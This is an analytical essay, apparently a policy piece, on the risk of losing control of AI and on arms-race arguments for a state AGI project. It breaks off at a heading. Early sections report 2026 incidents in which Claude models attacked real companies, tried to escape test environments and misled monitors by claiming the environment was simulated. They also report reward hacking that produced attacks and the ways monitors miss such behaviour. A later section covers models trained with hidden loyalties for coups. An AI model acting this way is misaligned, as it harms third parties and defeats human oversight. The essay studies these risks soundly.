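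It evidently did not spread far enough to prevent the 2026 incidents, in which models that were all newer than Haiku 4.5 attacked real companies. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that any model was this misaligned, partly because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over surprisingly well, but developers cannot yet predict how far, and they may discover its limits only after something has gone wrong.

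The causes are also uncertain. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models* attributes the old blackmail behavior to the original training on text, which later training on ordinary conversations had not corrected. Anthropic suspects that attempts to break out of a test environment come from reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by cheating. It tested this in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight regular models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude that researchers had trained to cheat did in 38% of runs. This is some of the clearest experimental support for the worry that rewarding the wrong thing in training can produce harmful behavior in very different situations.

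Mythos 5 also shows how an ordinary product decision can affect the risk. Anthropic trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. The company worried that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version's scores on alignment tests were slightly worse but within the normal range of variation, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though nobody had intended to trade safety for convenience.

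The newer models are better on most of these measures. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. In simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment 59% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations, and a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently outside it.

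Monitoring is the second line of defense, and its record is mixed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions, the rate rose to about 50%. Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. Lindsey adds that the latest version, Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models in general are becoming harder to monitor.

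### How fast the models are improving

Developers found and corrected many of these faults after they occurred. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how quickly the models change. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to internal data for 11 weeks and let it interview about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that most details about the technology and its risks had previously come from the companies themselves.

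METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's rough guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

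Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. The measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to more complex work. He still considers the central finding significant, particularly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

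Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning is that better models come from more computing power as well as from better ideas. If computing power grows at its old rate, ideas have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding ideas in turn takes both labor and experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally:

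rate of new ideas = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding ideas twice as fast takes four times the labor, and three times as fast takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates the necessary increase at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. She says that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

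Both the square root and the equal weight given to labor and experiments in this "naive" calculation are assumptions about how research works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The pattern that fitted best was two straight lines, meaning a change from one steady speed to a faster one, whereas the most alarming forecasts depend on progress that keeps getting faster.

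Google DeepMind, by contrast, told Decrypt in October 2026 that it saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually strong results of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

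Anthropic and DeepMind may be in different positions. They also use different indexes, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole field is consistent with one developer speeding up more than the rest. Twice the speed is not an established fact about AI in general, but DeepMind's account is no reason to ignore the best available evidence about Anthropic.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

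The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 shows why the speed of AI progress matters for correcting problems. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. If the company's models were improving twice as fast as before, they made about fourteen months of progress at the old rate in those seven months. By then, Anthropic had already built Mythos 5, which did something worse.

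### Whether people could regain control

Anthropic was slow to notice the incidents, but it could still act on them. The software library removed the malicious package in less than an hour. The company could restart its models, examine their behavior, add new monitors and train successors that did better in tests. None of the four incidents tested whether people could stop a model that was resisting.

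The evidence shows that commercial-grade AI systems can take harmful actions that nobody intended, against real targets and for hours at a time, but it does not show that people would be unable to regain control.

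## Why do some researchers think the risk is small or misdescribed?

People who doubt that AI will escape human control have different and sometimes conflicting reasons, so evidence against one view may not weaken the others. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but expects change to be slow enough for people to stay in charge. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks engineers can build AI that keeps to the objectives they set. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, considers AGI close to impossible and suspects that talk of it mostly helps people with something to sell. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute takes superintelligence very seriously, but thinks the main danger is the power it would give people, whether or not it obeys them.

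### Slow adoption and strong institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call it a tool that people can and should control, and argue that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A new method changes little until companies turn it into products and other people reorganize their work around those products, a process Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are costly. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers had to show that the cars were safe on easier roads before moving them to harder ones.

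Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about a machine's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence. They argue that people can decide how much power to give it. They recommend audits, monitoring and the ordinary security principle of "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

In the fullest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The adopters that matter most for loss of control are the AI labs, governments and armed forces, and the labs have few rules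 to slow them down. The group agrees that monitoring and restricted access work on systems of roughly human ability, but doubts that they would work on much more capable ones, just as a good password stops an ordinary hacker but not a determined intelligence agency.

Events in 2026 have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about institutions better than their claims about control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organizational change will limit how fast it has effects. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is compatible with this,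 since mathematicians can check a proof.

That summer's intrusions seem to weaken the claim that control needs no technical breakthrough. Its defenders can fairly say that an ordinary security mistake caused them, and that an ordinary institution, a software library, quickly removed the malicious package. But Anthropic took seven months to notice one of the incidents, and it has more expertise than almost anyone who will use its models. Audits and monitoring may still be the right tools, but they evidently don't work reliably yet.

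Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for human ability to be the limit in either case. This disagreement may not matter much for loss of control, since Claude needed neither skill to enter a real company's database.

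They have also made their reassurance more explicitly conditional. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as AI rapidly improving itself. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. By November the three researchers planned to measure progress towards such a discontinuity. They also wanted resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, to become central to managing the risks.

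### Building AI to stay within its objectives

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI below 0.01%, and calls the matching scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

LeCun argues that the desire to dominate is not part of intelligence. People have it because of how they evolved, and engineers don't need to add it to a machine. In a 2022 paper he sketched a design in which a machine predicts the results of its possible actions, scores how undesirable each result is, and chooses the action with the lowest total score. Some of the scoring rules are hard-wired, so the machine cannot change them by learning. He has long regarded today's language models as a dead end, partly because they don't plan in this way.

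This would deal with one serious problem, which is that developers cannot tell which goal training has produced. But they would still have to work out which costs to write. The robot that had to stack Lego bricks did exactly what its score rewarded, but the score didn't match what its developers wanted. A hard-wired cost also works only if the machine recognizes the situation it covers. A rule against attacking real companies might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5, which kept concluding that its target was simulated.

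The incidents of 2026 involved language models, so they did not test LeCun's design. But they make his position less reassuring in practice. Even if language models never reach human-level intelligence, as he predicts, they can already pursue a harmful plan for many hours, and they are what the leading labs are building. A government could fund a safer design, but if it were also trying to build AGI first, it would have a strong reason to use whatever already worked.

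### Whose interests the warnings serve

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay argues that hopes of an AI paradise and fears of an AI apocalypse both help to sell products and policies. He says AI companies gain from safety rules that burden smaller competitors, while defense contractors gain from the prospect of China or Russia winning the race. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks machines don't care about anything and so can't supply the judgment that decisions about war require. He worries instead about overconfident commanders, long wars that AI fails to win, and a financial crisis when investors lose faith in AI.

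*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep everyone safe. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the money, chips, institutions and politics that any future AI would depend on. Many of the papers tied the danger to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, so focusing on a speculative takeover takes time away from present harms, such as the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

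These are good reasons to check the evidence, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, since people can profit from warning about a real danger. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Companies don't always exaggerate, either. Anthropic's first account of its models' intrusions was milder than its later one. Some people also give warnings against their own interests. In *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, CBS News (2026) reported that the researcher spoke out after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns.

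The review by Bareis and colleagues is a fair criticism of the papers it covers, but they searched for those papers in September 2024 and left out work not published in indexed journals. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system can plan and understand its situation, so the review's point about consciousness does not affect it. Lindsay's prediction still stands, partly because he defines AGI as one system that exceeds people in every area, but a much less capable system could still be hard to stop.

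Lindsay's suspicion also applies to the case for a government project. If interested parties exaggerate what superintelligence could do, they may be exaggerating both the danger of losing control of it and the military advantage of getting it first.

### The danger of an obedient system

Nielsen disputes only how people describe the danger. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental problem is the raw power of artificial superintelligence, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a "rogue" AI implausible. He also thinks much alignment research, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

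He is right that control would not be enough. If AI made it easy to design a new pathogen, a perfectly obedient system would be a disaster in the wrong hands. But the 2026 intrusions make it harder to treat disobedience as a side issue, since nobody had ordered those models to attack real companies.

Nielsen's is perhaps the most awkward of the skeptical positions for a government project, because it implies that a state that builds AGI would be dangerous even if its scientists succeeded. The other positions offer some reassurance about such a state.

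### What experts estimate

The best recent estimates come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period.

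The answers depended heavily on how much AI improves by 2030. If it remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. In this second scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

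These results are hard to compare with the best-known older survey, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that survey's results alongside those of a Harvard audience that answered a slightly modified version of the same question before the event.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
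| The same experts | The same outcome after rapid progress | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same outcome as in 2023 | 40–60% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the difference. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, answered more than two years later, and were asked a question that included the word "unimpeded". The choice of average matters too, because a minority in the 2023 survey gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median.

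The 2023 survey also showed the effect of wording more directly. Another group of researchers answered a question about the same outcome that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median estimate was higher, at 10%. This is logically odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine.

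The 2026 panel did not measure loss of control directly. Under its question, a plague that terrorists designed with an obedient AI would count, but a takeover that left most people alive would not.

Estimates are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks over the next five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the number of experts at 272. The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, describes a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them. With practical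 safety measures, the number fell to five. These included AI with dangerous capabilities, inequality and the centralization of power, so experts who worry about extreme risks don't necessarily neglect social ones.

Estimates of the risk also depend on which experts are asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. One expert's warning is even less representative. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

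Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any of these estimates to set policy. An insurer can price a driver's risk from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past record and no agreed model. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is largely true of nuclear war, where skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. Both points seem right. The estimates are too unreliable to distinguish a 3% risk from a 6% risk, but being unable to calculate the risk doesn't justify treating it as zero.

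There is also some evidence that experts underestimate the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. At a constant yearly rate, that is about a 6% chance each year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was solved a year later. This is a reason to give the panel's rapid-progress scenario more weight, though one surprise doesn't discredit the panel.

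### What this means for a government project

If the risk of losing control is negligible, a government project should be judged only by its effects on war, security, the economy and political freedom. None of these effects is trivial. In the rapid scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

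Even a risk of a few per cent weighs heavily beside those dangers. A catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population would kill more than 800 million people, so each percentage point of risk is equivalent to more than 8 million expected deaths. A project that reduced the risk from 5% to 4% would be worth an enormous amount of money, and one that raised it from 5% to 6% would be justified only if it prevented something comparably terrible. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks, a level that would normally make safety measures mandatory.

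Narayanan and Kapoor's argument offers little reassurance to people who want a government to race for superintelligence. If slow adoption and strong institutions limit what AI can do, they also limit the military advantage of finishing first. But if AI improves fast enough to let one country defeat all the others, those limits no longer hold, and the experts' higher estimates of the risk are the relevant ones.

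## Why would a democratic government's project be better than a rival state's?

The case for getting there first has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage.
2. If no democracy builds it first, a rival state will, and will use it to entrench authoritarian rule at home and extend it abroad.
3. A democracy would use the same power with more restraint.

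If all three are true, a democracy should build AGI first. An American company could do that too, so supporters of a government project also have to show that a company would lose the race, abuse AGI or let spies steal it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of this argument in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists that make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the resulting advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he treats as a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq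 lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the losing side. A superintelligent military might find submarines that are now too quiet to detect, sabotage missiles with swarms of tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could compete by building power stations and data centers faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. A Chinese leader who won could command robot soldiers that never mutiny and use AI to check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a political system in which people can discover and correct their mistakes. His case doesn't depend on American values being superior.

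He also wants a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, and a country only two months ahead could not. Once China saw that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on Chinese AI.

In the second chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that a government should be in charge. He worries about Chinese spies and doubts that private labs would slow down together when the work became dangerous. He also thinks nobody should want a chief executive to command what would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in the world.

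Yet he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expects the government to take over by 2027 or 2028 whether or not anyone recommends it. He is not confident it will do the job well, and expects it to act late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb, when officials initially gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he makes a race for national survival more likely by telling officials that it is unavoidable. This seems right, at least for an essay that many people in Washington might read. His prediction also can't show that the project he predicts would be good, so the case for wanting it still depends on the three premises.

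### A coalition without a state project

Dario Amodei accepts much of this argument, but his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* proposes instead that democracies refuse to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centers, and use AI to strengthen their own armed forces and intelligence services. A coalition of democracies that was far enough ahead could then defend itself and contain autocracies. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes an earlier essay in which he called the aim "robust military superiority" and proposed sharing AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

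Companies could build all the AI in this plan and sell it to governments. Amodei has since asked for more state power over the release of models, but not over their development. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes his June 2026 proposal, in which outside assessors would test the most powerful models and the state could block or reverse the release of one that posed an unacceptable risk, including a risk of losing control. Amodei has an interest in a plan that leaves companies like his in business, but his plan shows that someone can believe all three premises and still not want a government to run the work.

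Both plans are open to the objection of Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, that nobody may be able to control the result.

### Would the winner have a decisive advantage?

If a century of military progress takes a decade, as in Aschenbrenner's figures, technology is advancing ten times as fast as before. A country two years behind would then be roughly 20 years behind at the old pace, as Iraq was in 1991. A seven-month gap, which has been China's average, would equal about six years. That is a serious disadvantage, but plenty of armies fight with much older equipment. For seven months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast as normal.

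Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, because the leader might then have superintelligence while its rival had something close to human ability. But the Gulf War coalition won with weapons it had already built and troops it had already trained. A superintelligent engineer could perhaps design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to find the materials, build the factory, test the interceptor and make thousands more. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do this quickly, so his argument also requires an industrial revolution before the rival catches up.

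*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI with electricity, which becomes useful in war only when people combine it with radios, factories and radar. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, is a weapon as soon as someone assembles it. If AI is more like electricity, adopting it widely may matter more than inventing the best version.

Hacking is the best counterexample. It needs no factories, and the intrusions of 2026 showed that AI agents can already break into real companies. A much more capable AI hacker might shut down an enemy's communications or air defenses within hours. But an enemy with nuclear weapons can still retaliate if only a few of them survive. If a surprise attack disabled 99% of a country's 300 nuclear weapons, the country could still destroy three cities with the rest.

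Amodei is less certain than Aschenbrenner about this. He worries that powerful AI could find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that the nuclear deterrent might still work, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. The possibility that deterrence could fail is a sensible reason for a country to worry about a rival's AI but a poor reason to expect victory, because a leader who thought a first strike was 90% likely to succeed would still be accepting a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation.

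It is also unclear whether a large American lead would make the world safer. In *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilizing. He points out that the only time anyone dropped atomic bombs was when the United States had a monopoly on them. This is a single case from the end of a world war, and the United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using the bomb again. But it is still some evidence against the argument that a monopoly is safest in the right hands.

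Nobody has yet shown that AI will make the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires, or that the leader could quickly turn such a leap into weapons.

### What China is building, and how far behind it is

China has the means to compete. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a national project, calls China a genuine competitor because of its skilled researchers, energy production and, for now, access to chips. The evidence that China's government is racing toward superintelligence is much weaker.

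*Two Loops* (Luong 2026) finds that China has fully committed to open AI. The paper comes from the commission that had recommended an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, so more people use the models, which helps the labs improve them. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper's subtitle describes the result as industrial dominance. China's government would presumably not let its companies publish their weights if it thought they were close to a decisive weapon, although it could stop them if it changed its mind.

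China's official plans also show little sign of a race to superintelligence. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2025 "AI Plus" policy concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Chinese officials also say that AI must always remain under human control, including in the Global AI Governance Initiative they published in 2023. Such statements are weak evidence, since a government with a secret superintelligence program would probably say the same things. But a supporter of racing needs some evidence that such a program exists, and what China does in public looks more like an attempt to lead in using AI.

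On how far behind China is, the answer depends on who measures. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026 a US government testing center put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in the center's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

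Two reports from last autumn measured China's AI lag behind the US in different units, so their figures may both be right even though they seem to conflict. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months. If the leader's score rises by 5% a year, a model 3% behind is also about seven months behind. A small gap in scores can therefore mean a long delay, and the delay is what matters in a race.

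The average also doesn't show how broad the Chinese industry is. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against dozens of strong Chinese labs. Those dozens of labs may matter a great deal if AI's effects come from wide use, but they matter little if whoever finishes first gets a decisive weapon.

American companies have stayed ahead of China without a state project. China could still overtake them if it stole their models, if it obtained far more computing power, or if the United States stopped development. Governments can influence access to computing power without running a lab. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic described the democracies'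 lead in computing power as substantial. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs and benefits from export controls, but Luong also finds that a shortage of computing power constrains those labs.

### What China would do with it

The premise is that a Chinese superintelligence would entrench authoritarian rule at home and extend it abroad. The evidence is much stronger for the claim about rule at home. China's government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and, as Amodei points out, has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs. He thinks the people most likely to suffer from its AI are the Chinese themselves.

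The Chinese government's actions abroad are harder to predict. Aschenbrenner cites its threats against Taiwan and its desire for a world order centered on China, but he admits he doesn't know its intentions. Other governments might be unwilling to risk being conquered, even if the chance is small.

Finishing first would do much less to prevent repression inside China than to limit China's power abroad. A Chinese government that got powerful AI seven months after the Americans could still use it to watch its own citizens. Amodei fears that even if no power could conquer the others, the world might split into spheres in which each autocracy was almost impossible to overthrow. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal could have the same result, since it promises not to interfere in China's affairs. To prevent an AI-backed dictatorship in China, the winner would have to coerce a nuclear-armed state, which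 would be hard to reconcile with restraint.

### Could a dictatorship last forever?

Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died without a successor, the ruler's allies turned on one another, soldiers refused to shoot, the public revolted or a foreign army invaded. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could remove basically all of these threats. Amodei writes that autocrats still need people to carry out ordinary repression, and that there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be.

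A dictatorship could be a catastrophe without being permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a century is about 13%. If AI cuts the yearly chance of falling to 0.1%, the regime's chance of lasting a century rises to about 90%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37%.

AI could do a lot to protect a dictator from revolts and disobedient soldiers, but it is less clear what it could do about succession. A dictator could order AI systems to enforce the same policies forever, but after the dictator's death the systems themselves would be interpreting those orders, with nobody above them to correct a mistake. A stable dictatorship therefore depends on very good alignment, and the dictator would also lose power if the AI stopped obeying.

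Such a regime could probably arise outside China too, because robot soldiers and perfect surveillance would protect an American dictator just as well as a Chinese one.

### Would a democracy use the power with more restraint?

The claim that an elected government would be a safer owner of AGI than the Chinese Communist Party is easy to defend. A one-party state starts without free elections or independent courts, whereas a democracy would first have to lose them. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears most, and democracies that are strong in AI second. But this is a very low standard, because a democratic project could be safer than a Chinese one and still have a good chance of ending in tyranny.

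Laws restrain a democratic leader mostly because other people refuse to help break them. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and martial law lasted about six hours. If the troops had been drones that followed every order, the vote might not have happened.

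Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and each of them has some power to refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a small group could seize power without persuading anyone. They describe three ways in which this might happen:

| Route to a coup | How it would work | A possible safeguard |
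|---|---|---|
| AI that is loyal to one leader | A president or general replaces people with AI systems that obey that person rather than the law | Train the systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup |
| Secret loyalties | Someone on the project trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which then spreads through the government and the armed forces | Let outsiders inspect the model and how developers trained it |
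| Exclusive access | One group keeps the best AI to itself and uses it to plan, hack and design weapons | Give several independent institutions access |

A government project could make all three easier. The government already has an army in which it could deploy the AI. Secrecy would keep out the people best placed to find a hidden loyalty, and security would give the government a reason to deny other institutions access. In their separate work on centralization, Hadshar and Davidson also worry that merging the leading labs would leave nobody able to counterbalance the project.

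The problem is worse if the system is as powerful as the argument for racing requires. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could probably also defeat the police and soldiers who protect American courts. If it were too weak to threaten American institutions, it would probably be too weak to defeat every foreign military, and there would be less reason to hurry. Some weapons, such as missile interceptors, defend against foreign militaries without threatening domestic institutions. But a system that can invent interceptors can also invent weapons that do threaten those institutions, and the people who control the system decide which weapons it invents.

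A democracy can slide into authoritarianism without a coup, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that this becomes more likely when national security is combined with AI's ability to gather information on citizens. For example, Amodei says it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every public conversation. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the opinions and loyalties of most citizens. He wants new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and would allow democracies to use AI for defense in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic ...", such as domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

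Aschenbrenner's best reply is that democracies already live with this danger. The US military could seize power today if it wanted to. In his view, a constitution, courts and habits of obedience to the law prevent this and have withstood hundreds of years of testing, and nobody gives private companies nuclear arsenals as an extra safeguard. He says the special boards meant to govern AI labs failed their first test. He is presumably thinking of OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

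The comparison with company boards is fair. The appeal to history is weaker than it looks, because one of the checks that Aschenbrenner says have worked for centuries is that generals can refuse illegal orders. That record comes from governments with human soldiers, so it is much weaker evidence about a government whose army has no people in it who could refuse. He does propose that Congress be involved, unlike in the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate might confirm the project's senior officials. These steps are useful, but the Senate would vote before the officials had the AI and were tempted to misuse it.

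### Could a company be worse?

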